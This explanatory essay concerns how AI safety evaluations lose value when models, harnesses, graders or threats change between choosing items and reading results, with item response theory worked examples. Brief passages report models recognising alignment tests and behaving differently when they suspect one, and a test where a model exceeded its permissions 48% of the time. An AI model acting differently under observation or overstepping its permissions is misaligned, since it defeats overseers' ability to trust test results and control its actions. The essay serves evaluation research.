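# Choosing AI safety evaluation items in advance when capabilities or circumstances change before the results arrive

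## What is fixed before an evaluation and what it is meant to decide

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test whose result helps decide whether to release an AI system, to whom, and with which safeguards. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes and independent groups evaluate them too. Evaluators usually have to choose the questions before the model is finished, and months can pass in between. In that time the model gets stronger, attackers learn new techniques, and the grading software may change. A test designed for the old circumstances may then be a poor guide to the new ones. Rewriting it at the last moment creates a different problem, because whoever rewrites it can steer the result.

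### Items, suites and graders

An item is one question, task or attack prompt that an evaluator gives to an AI system and scores, such as a multiple-choice question about virology, flawed software for the system to break into, or a request it should refuse. A suite is the set of items in one evaluation, which the evaluator draws from a larger stock of scored items called an item bank. A red-team suite consists of attacks, which are prompts that try to get a system to do what its developer has tried to prevent. A grader turns each response into a score. It can be a human expert, a short program that checks for the right answer, or a second language model that uses a rubric, which is a written description of what a response must contain to earn each score.

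Terminology varies between authors. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks itself. Ten governments' evaluation bodies wrote the guide, which the Network completed in July 2026 according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses "evaluation suite" for several evaluations that together inform one decision about risk.

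Evaluations also differ in what they measure. A capability test measures whether a system can do something, such as break into a server when its safeguards are off. A safety test checks whether the system will actually misbehave, for instance by going along with a criminal's request or by acting differently when nobody seems to be watching. Most red-team suites are safety tests. A human study measures whether people get further with the system than with what they already had, such as an internet search. The results can differ for the same model. It may be able to write an attack, refuse to write it for anyone who asks plainly, and still be of little use to a novice who gets past the refusal.

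These tests all give stronger evidence that a model has a capability or a bad tendency than that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right prompt, tool or extra training. They also argue that bad behaviour in a test is real evidence of a bad tendency, while good behaviour is only weak evidence of a good one because the system may have recognised the test. The case for releasing a model usually depends on what it failed or declined to do, which is the weaker evidence.

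Written guidance is most developed for automated capability tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guide explicitly excludes red-teaming, tests of tendencies and human studies. NIST's draft on human studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, appeared only on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February.

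### From the question to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model in September. In January, the developer starts preparing a test of whether the model could help someone attack a company's computer network.

The first thing to fix is the question the evaluation should answer. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to work backwards from the decision: who will use the result and for what, which threat worries them, which capability the attacker would lack without the model, and at what level that capability becomes dangerous. In their example, the threat is a software developer who works inside a power plant or similar facility. This attacker already has general programming skill, so the items should instead test what the model might add, which is the ability to move unnoticed from one machine to the next inside the network.

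The evaluator then picks the items. The Network suggests surveying the public benchmarks, reading some of their items by hand, and checking whether their difficulty suits the purpose. It also warns evaluators of the strongest models to watch for "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. The developer in the example chooses 40 cyber tasks. Its best model in January solves 14 of them, which seems about right because other models could score well above or below that, though the developer can judge difficulty only by the models it has.

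Evaluators in principle settle the grader along with the items, but they often finish it later because the first responses reveal gaps in the rubric. The Network accepts such refinements if evaluators record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It also wants them to check a model grader against human judgements on a sample. The 40 tasks use a simple grader, a program that checks whether the model has found a piece of text hidden on a target machine.

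The pass rule must set both what counts as solving one task (one success in ten attempts is a much looser standard than six in ten) and what total leads to what action. Gekker and colleagues insist that people should agree on the threshold during design and not argue about it once results are in. Under the developer's rule, a model that solves fewer than 30 of the 40 tasks goes on general release with the usual safeguards, and a model that solves 30 or more goes only to customers the developer has vetted.

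Developers write such rules into public or semi-public frameworks. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 for makers of the most advanced models, a developer defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. These formal deadlines are fairly late for the choice that most needs to be made early. On a short schedule, the two-week deadline could fall in the middle of testing, since the chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Developers may also update a framework later if they log what they changed and why.

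Evaluators then run the evaluation, which also takes judgement. Models often do badly under default settings, so evaluators try different prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning before they trust a low score, a process called elicitation. The Network recommends that evaluators tune on one part of the items and take the final score from another part that they have not looked at, with a rough split of 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the score. With 40 tasks, that would leave only eight to twelve for the score. The developer in the example would do better to tune on other tasks and keep all 40 for the score.

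Outside evaluators have little time to do any of this. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods disclosed in system cards (documents that developers publish with a model) and in reports by METR, an independent evaluation group.

| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Disclosed period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
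| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't disclose an access period, so the listed periods may not be typical. Still, nearly all of them are well short of 20 business days. A few days is not long enough to write a new suite, so an evaluator with a week of access mostly runs the tests it already has. The evaluation group Apollo Research got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop.

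The report follows soon after the evaluation, and the evaluator may not fully control it. For GPT-5, METR shared preliminary results on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. The Commission's chapter asks developers to report to the EU's AI Office by the day of release, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. The report must contain all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for release would no longer hold.

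The last step is deciding whether to go ahead. A developer that follows the chapter does so only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for, among other things, improvements in the model after the test. It also has to revisit that judgement. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it. In the example, the items are chosen about eight months before the run, the run and the report take a few weeks, and the decision may stand until the following March.

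### Forty tasks in September

In September the model turns out to be far stronger than anything the developer had in January. This is a capability jump, which is one kind of shift. A shift is any change between choosing the items and reading the results that alters what the results mean.

Suppose the developer keeps its tasks, and the model solves all 40. It has hit the ceiling, the point at which a model passes nearly every item, so its score no longer distinguishes it from a stronger model. Under the pass rule, the developer would still release the model to vetted customers only. But a model that can barely solve the hardest of the 40 tasks would get the same score as one that can break into well-defended networks without help, and vetting customers might be enough for the first but quite inadequate for the second. The developer can't learn from the suite which kind of model it has, and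 by September the decision may depend on that.

Suppose instead that the developer swaps in 40 harder tasks, and the model solves 18. Taken literally, the January rule now permits general release, so a much stronger model is treated more leniently. The developer should change the threshold too. But someone has to choose the new tasks and threshold in September, when the release date is close and they may already know from trial runs which sorts of task the model fails. A person who wants the release to go ahead could choose tasks of those sorts. This is cherry-picking, which means choosing items, analyses or results after seeing which ones favour a conclusion. An honest person has the same defensible options, and a reader of the final report cannot easily tell an honest choice from a cherry-picked one.

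### Three aims that pull apart

The developer wants three things from its suite. The suite should be informative about the new model, which requires items that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Its results should be comparable with earlier ones, so that the developer can see whether and how much the risk has grown since January. The suite should also be protected against selection by any interested party, including the developer, so that outsiders have a reason to believe the results.

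Keeping the 40 tasks helps with comparison and protection but provides less information, while replacing them all does the reverse. Keeping half is a compromise on all three, and someone still has to choose which half. An outside body can hold the items instead. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme of this kind, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they have not seen. This takes the choice away from the developer, but sealed items can still become too easy, as open ones can.

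The Network's guide calls for all three. It warns against saturated benchmarks, requires the same scoring criteria and graders across the models an evaluator compares, and treats planning experiments before the evaluator gets access to the model as best practice. It does not rank them or explain what to give up when they conflict.

Three techniques from older fields of testing and statistics each help mainly with one of the aims. Adaptive testing uses a rule to choose each item based on the responses so far, so strong models soon get harder items than weak ones. This helps with the aim of gaining information, provided the item bank contains items hard enough for the model being tested.

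Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that jointly estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of items, such as their difficulty. Evaluators can use it to compare two AI systems that took different items, because it can place both on the same scale if enough shared items or shared systems connect the two sets of items.

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan before anyone sees the data. The plan states what the evaluators will test, how they will analyse the results and what they will conclude from each outcome. It offers protection because readers can check the report against it, but if it names 40 tasks that turn out to be too easy, the evaluators are still bound to use them.

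## Changes that spoil an evaluation before it reports

In the example of the 40 cyber tasks, the model became too strong for the tasks. Other things can also change between January and September. The developer might upgrade the software that lets the model use tools, or switch to a new grader. Someone might post solutions to the tasks online. Criminals might adopt a kind of attack that none of the tasks covers.

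Changes in capabilities or circumstances can make a result empty or misleading. A result is empty if the score would have been the same whatever the answer to the evaluators' question. It is misleading if the score is clear, and perhaps accurate, but measures something other than what the evaluators set out to measure. Misleading results are generally worse because they are harder to notice. A misleading 22 out of 40 looks like any other result, while an empty 40 out of 40 at least looks odd.

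| What changes | An example | Usual damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model outgrows the items | The new model solves all 40 tasks | Empty |
| The people or the comparison group | Volunteers who are supposed to work without AI refuse to take part | Misleading |
| The tools around the model | New software lets the model remember its earlier reasoning | Misleading |
| The grader | A stricter grader rejects answers that the old one accepted | Misleading |
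| The items leak | Solutions reach the model's training data | Misleading, and in the end empty |
| The threat | Attackers turn to a method that the tasks don't cover | Misleading for the decision |

Publishing the results also adds delay. METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot of the model. By then METR had published a newer assessment of Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and the summary refers readers to that assessment for METR's broader view.

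### Models that outgrow their items

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compiled published scores for 34 models released up to March 2026. The top five on SWE-bench were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, but their scores on a set of graduate-level science questions spanned 9.1 points. The coding scores barely distinguished the five models, and someone who looked only at those scores might have concluded that the models were equally good at everything.

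Safety-relevant test suites reach the ceiling too. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Such a score can't distinguish the model from a stronger one, but it shows that the model can do everything the items test, which may be alarming enough to settle a decision about safeguards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

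A stronger model can also spoil a test by recognising it. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like bait. A good score on an alignment test may then show only how a model behaves when it suspects a test. The same improvement that leaves a capability suite with nothing to measure can therefore make an alignment suite misleading.

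### METR's developer study

The best-documented case of participants spoiling a study comes from METR's research on developer productivity. METR wanted to know how much AI tools speed up software developers, since this affects how fast AI could accelerate AI research. In the first study, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

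In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with the same basic design and newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned and METR recruited 47 others from a wider range of projects, for a total of 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

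METR called these data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from them. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

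The bias very likely makes AI look less useful than it was. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that take five hours each with or without AI. All ten tasks would take 80 hours without AI and 44 hours with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the eight, METR would measure no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because it makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that developers submit.

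Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining times without AI are too short, which again hides some of AI's benefit. The recorded hours were also unreliable because developers running several AI agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. It isn't obvious which way that error goes.

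So the follow-up measured something narrower than METR had intended, which was how much AI helps on tasks that people are still willing to do without it. METR judged the result likely to be a lower bound on the true effect for these developers, and thought that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the missing people are the most enthusiastic users of AI, whom METR may care about most. In safety work, a lower bound can also show only that an effect is large enough to worry about, not that it is small enough to ignore.

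The pay cut also makes the two studies harder to compare. METR believes the developers' rising expectations of AI explain most of the selection, but the pay changed at the same time, so no one can tell from the data how much each contributed. An evaluator who expects the world to change during a study therefore has a good reason to keep the rest of the study the same.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first study, suggests that even an unbiased follow-up would not have justified concluding that AI went from slowing developers down by 19% to speeding them up by 18% within a year. If the effect of AI varied between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, a repeat of the first study could plausibly have found that developers took anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even if AI had not improved. That range depends heavily on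 how much variation is assumed, and two studies by the same group, with a similar design and some of the same people, probably vary less than separate medical trials do. Still, METR considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of any change, although conversations with participants led it to think that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026.

### What a fixed task gives up

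In early 2026, METR listed several possible changes to its study design. Shorter and better-paid experiments might get more people to comply. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the study would be worse at detecting an effect. METR could also give everyone the same task, to do with or without AI.

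In November 2026 METR tried a version of the last idea in which everybody had AI. The pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

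The new design removes the choices that caused most of the problems. Participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, and nobody has to work without AI. But METR can no longer measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, which was its original question. The pilot results are consistent with Fable 5 making people about 3.6 times as fast as they would be alone, if Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed on this task, or 1.8 times as fast, if Opus 4.6 made no difference.

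It also leaves out the developers' own mix of work. Making a script run faster has a clear numerical score, and a lot of software work doesn't. People also change what they work on when they get better tools. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a METR analysis from May 2026, separates the benefit of AI on people's old tasks, on their new tasks and in the value of what they produce, and shows that these can differ substantially. A fixed task can measure only the first of these, and only for that task.

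I think the trade is reasonable if the question is whether one model is more useful than the last.

But the older model will also become outdated. In a year or two, people may be as reluctant to work with Opus 4.6 for eight hours as they now are to work without AI.

A comparison group can also change even if nobody refuses to join it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure harmful uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives people, as the ratio of the performance of people with the model to that of people with only search engines and other ordinary tools. Suppose that in January 60% of novices with the model complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, against 12% without it. The ratio is 5, which the paper gives as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect. By September, ordinary search engines offer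 much better AI answers, and 30% succeed without the model. The ratio falls to 2, though novices with the model do as well as before.

Both ratios are correct. The second measures what the developer's release would add to a world that has already become more dangerous, so it doesn't show that the model has become safer. Studies of this kind are particularly vulnerable to such changes because they can take months while models advance from week to week, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out.

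### The setup around the model

ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast a test suite can go out of date, and how much its results depend on the software around the model. It consists of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not only on how many games it solves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the strongest AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on the 18th.

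That 100% comes from an adapted setup. On the standard one, the same model scored 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The setups differ in their harness, the software that controls what tools a model can use, what it remembers and how it receives the task. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest part of a game's record when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

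The official scores, on games that ARC Prize does not publish, show a similar gap for newer models.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, six months after the launch. The developer in the example has eight months between choosing its tasks and running them, so a suite like this one could go from nearly impossible to too easy to be of much use. The suite was also of little use at the start, because scores near zero can't distinguish between models any better than scores near 100%.

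However, whether the suite has reached its ceiling depends on the setup. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's scores on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, with the best at the highest reasoning setting, so the games could still separate stronger from weaker performance. With the adapted setup, every reasoning setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the same games could barely separate them.

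OpenAI argued in July that evaluators should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other or over time, but a decision about release should depend more on what the model can do with the tools its users will have. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, which seems right.

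A plan that fixes the items but not the setup therefore leaves a lot undecided. For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness alone changed the score by 37 points. OpenAI reported the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, as one would expect from a company that wants its model to look capable. Developers have the opposite incentive in tests for dangerous capabilities, and one that wants a low score could choose the bare setup and describe it as standard.

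In January, the developer with the 40 cyber tasks should choose the harness and its version, the tools, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the spending limit, and then keep them the same. If customers will have a better harness by September, the developer may need to use that one as well. It can then run the new model in both harnesses and the January model in the new one. Otherwise it won't know how much of any rise from 14 solved tasks is due to the model.

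### Graders and leaked items

A change of grader can move a score just as far while the model's answers stay the same. SWE-bench Verified accepts a software fix if it passes a set of automatic tests. A March 2026 METR study found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes written by recent AI agents. If 60 fixes out of 100 pass the tests, only about 30 might satisfy the maintainers. Either number could be useful, but an evaluator who used the tests in January and human reviewers in September could report that the model's ability had halved when only the standard had changed. If the grader is a language model, a routine update can change the standard without the evaluation team noticing, unless they have the new version mark some old answers again.

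If a task and its solution leak into the training data, a model may pass from memory, and the score then partly measures what the model has seen. This is one form of item drift, a change over time in how difficult or informative an item is. A leaked capability item makes a model look more able than it is. A leaked refusal item can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse that particular request but not similar ones. If the leak spreads until every model passes, the item also becomes empty, because it no longer distinguishes between models.

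Keeping tasks secret slows this down, so the ARC Prize team reports top scores only on its semi-private and private task sets, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains. But secrecy does not prevent the other shifts. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% even though the scored games were not public.

### When every score stays the same

An outside event is harder to classify, because it may change which scores matter without changing any of the scores. Suppose the September model is only somewhat better than the January one and solves 22 of the 40 tasks, so under the developer's rule it goes on general release. But in August, criminals used stolen passwords to shut down a chain of hospitals. Eight of the 40 tasks involve stolen passwords, and the model solves seven of those and 15 of the other 32.

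The total of 22 still measures what it measured before the attack, and a weaker or stronger model would have scored differently. But the people who decide on the release now mostly want to know about stolen passwords, and for them the total is misleading. The evaluators wouldn't discover this by running the tasks again, marking the answers again or comparing the model with older ones, because these checks look for faults in the measurement, and the change is in what people need to know.

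They may still be able to get some useful evidence if they kept the result for each item. Seven out of eight is a worrying sign, though eight tasks are few for a decision of this size. If the suite had contained no such tasks, it would have provided no evidence on the new question.

A new law can change the consequence of a result without spoiling it. If the law requires developers to vet customers once a model solves 20 of the tasks, the score of 22 still means the same thing, and the developer only has to apply the new threshold. But if the law requires developers to assess the risks of using a model inside their own company, a suite about outside attackers covers only part of what they now have to assess.

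The sorting still works for the last row of the table, a change of threat. Unlike the first five shifts, which disturb the relation between the model and its score, this one disturbs the relation between the score and the decision. Evaluators can't find it in their data and can only find it by asking again what information the decision requires.

After the hospital attack, someone who opposes the release can choose to cite the seven out of eight, while someone who supports it can insist on the original total. Tests built after an event have a similar problem. OpenAI created one in response to what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a platform for sharing AI models. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra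 never did. The question was worth asking, but a developer that builds a test around a known failure can also train its next model with that failure in mind, so improvement on the test is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has noticed yet.

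## How to measure what an item can tell you

Evaluators can calculate how much less informative items will become when a new model is too capable for them, even before that model exists. They can't do this for a change of threat. Item response theory (IRT) lets them estimate how much each response would add to what they know about a system.

### From a table to a curve

Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, where 1 means a pass and 0 a failure. Here are the results for four hypothetical systems on five items.

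| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| System 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| System 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| System 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Systems that pass | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | |

The row totals rank the systems and the column totals rank the tasks, but both depend on what else is in the table. System 3 would score lower if the tasks were harder, and Task D would look easier if the systems were stronger. IRT separates system ability from task difficulty by estimating a value for each system and each task.

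The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a pass as

P = 1/(1 + exp(-(θ - b)))

where θ (theta) is the ability of the system, b is the difficulty of the item, and exp is the exponential function. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. One unit above, its chance is 73%, and three units above it is 95%. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so evaluators have to choose where zero lies and how long a unit is. They often set the average ability of the systems in the table to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 3 then means three standard deviations above the average of the systems used for calibration.

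People who report only the number of passes more or less assume the Rasch model. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that the Rasch model must hold if the number of passes contains everything the responses reveal about ability and the responses are independent once ability is fixed. Systems 1 and 2 therefore get the same ability estimate, although they passed different tasks.

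The two-parameter model adds discrimination, written a:

P = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

The curve is steeper around *b* when *a* is larger. A system whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a 62% chance of passing if *a* is 0.5 and an 82% chance if *a* is 1.5. If *a* is 0, strong and weak systems are equally likely to pass, so the item can't be used to distinguish them. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Those questions were hard for most of the systems in the data, so many of the answers were probably close to guesses.

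Under this model the estimated ability depends on which items a system passed, because each pass counts in proportion to a. If Task C is sharper than Task B, System 2 now comes out ahead of System 1. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, warns that readers can easily misinterpret such differences if evaluators don't say which notion of capability they are using. The extra parameter does seem to be worth having. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each one. (On items like theirs, "ability" can mean a tendency to refuse.)

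A third parameter, c, allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 - c)/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

For a question with four options, c is around 0.25, since even a very weak system is right about a quarter of the time. The chance of a pass at θ = b is then 62.5% instead of 50%. For a task that requires finding hidden text on a server, c is practically zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the guessing parameter improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, and on none under a stricter criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

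Values of a are not directly comparable between papers that use different formulas. Takayama and Shimizu, for example, multiply a by 1.702 inside the exponential, so their value of 0.88 describes the same curve as 1.5 here.

### Information and the standard error

Suppose a suite has n identical items, and a system passes each with probability P. Two quantities determine how precisely the number of passes measures the system's ability.

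One is luck. If the system took many such suites, its number of passes would vary with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 - P)). The other is how strongly the expected number of passes responds to ability. The slope of the two-parameter curve is aP(1 - P), so one extra unit of ability would add about naP(1 - P) passes if the slope stayed the same. Dividing the first by the second turns an error in passes into an error in ability:

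√(nP(1 - P)) / (naP(1 - P)) = 1/√(n × a²P(1 - P))

Each item therefore contributes Fisher information of a²P(1 - P), which measures how much one response narrows the estimate of ability. If the items differ, evaluators add up their individual contributions. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total, so halving the error takes four times the information.

The factor P(1 - P) is 0.25 when the system has an even chance of passing, 0.09 when it has a 90% chance and about 0.01 when it has a 99% chance. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in terms of uncertainty: an outcome that is nearly certain beforehand adds almost no information. A surprise would add a lot, but surprises are rare by definition. Guessing also reduces information. For an item with c = 0.25, a response at θ = b gives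 40% less information than it would without guessing, because some of the passes are lucky.

This explains why Tasks A and E in the table contribute nothing to the ranking. Every system passed A and every system failed E, so removing both wouldn't change the order or the gaps between the totals. The responses also don't show exactly how difficult the two tasks are. Any sufficiently low difficulty fits Task A, and the fit keeps improving as the difficulty falls towards minus infinity. Evaluators usually drop such items before fitting. Land and Bikel (2026) dropped 1,685 of 20,986 items in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* because every generative model in their panel had given the same answer. Most were items that all the models got right, and many came from the safety categories.

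But an item that tells you nothing about some systems may still be informative about others. The table doesn't show whether Task E would be useful for testing a much stronger model or has a broken grader that no system can pass.

### The 40 tasks after a capability jump

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that each of the developer's 40 cyber tasks has a = 1.5 and b = 0, though real tasks would differ. The January model solved 14, which corresponds to an ability of about -0.4. The suite measures that model nearly as well as it would measure one at 0, so 0 is a convenient starting point.

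| Ability | Expected passes out of 40 | Information per task | Standard error | Tasks needed for the precision at ability 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0.5625 | 0.21 | 40 |
| 1 | 32.7 | 0.336 | 0.27 | 67 |
| 2 | 38.1 | 0.102 | 0.50 | 221 |
| 3 | 39.6 | 0.0244 | 1.01 | about 920 |

At ability 0, P is 0.5 and each task provides 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information. Forty tasks provide 22.5 units, so the standard error is 1/√22.5 = 0.21. At ability 3, P is 0.989 and each task provides 0.0244 units. Forty tasks then provide 0.98 units, and the standard error is 1.01. The developer would need 22.5/0.0244, or about 920, tasks of this kind to measure the stronger model as precisely as forty tasks measure a model at ability 0.

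The suite loses little information over the first unit of improvement, but by the third it is almost useless. A developer whose last few models each improved by about one unit might reasonably conclude that the suite is holding up. Sharper tasks would make this worse. Compared with an existing task, one with a = 3 gives four times as much information at ability 0, but less than a twentieth as much at ability 3. If the developer could find a task with b = 3 and a = 1.5 and confirm its difficulty in January, that single task would give as much information about the new model as 23 of the existing ones.

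The standard error of 1.01 is only a rough guide, because the formula works poorly when a system is expected to fail less than one task in total. A model at ability 3 would solve all 40 tasks about 64% of the time, and a model at ability 5 about 98% of the time. After a perfect score, the best-fitting ability is infinite. The evaluators can infer a lower limit, because a model below about 1.7 would have had less than a 5% chance of solving everything. They can't infer an upper limit, which is what they need when the capability is dangerous.

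Software can report a specific ability for a perfect score, even though such a score only sets a lower limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, like many others, estimate the most probable ability under the assumption that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the developer's tasks, that method gives a model that scores 40 out of 40 an estimated ability of about 2.2, whether its true ability is 3 or 6. Much of that estimate comes from the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones. When a model gets a perfect score, the evaluator should report "at least 1.7" and leave out the 2.2.

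### What the formulas take for granted

The accuracy of these calculations depends on how well three assumptions hold: that one trait (or a few that the evaluators name) explains the responses, that the responses are independent once ability is fixed, and that each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every system.

The one-trait assumption is more plausible for capabilities than for safety. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten capability benchmarks. Across the eight safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. A model that refuses nearly everything does well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones that sound harmful. If evaluators put both kinds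 of item on one scale, a middling ability estimate could mean that the model handles both fairly well or that it refuses nearly everything. Evaluators can instead estimate several abilities, but they then need enough items for each.

Items are not independent if they share something besides the ability they test. Suppose the 40 tasks are to find four pieces of hidden text on each of ten servers, and a model that can't log in to a server fails all four tasks there. In the extreme case, a model always passes or fails all four together, so the suite is only as informative as ten independent tasks. Its true standard error at ability 0 is then 0.42, twice what the formula gives.

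The evidence is mixed on how common this is. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked pairs of items for leftover correlation and found a noticeable amount in only about 1% of pairs on two benchmarks, probably because of shared templates or topics. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined over 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found dependence that persisted under every structure of abilities they tried. Both results can be true, because many correlations too weak to notice in single pairs can add up across a benchmark. Neither study covers tasks in which an AI agent works through many steps on a shared machine, where dependence is probably stronger.

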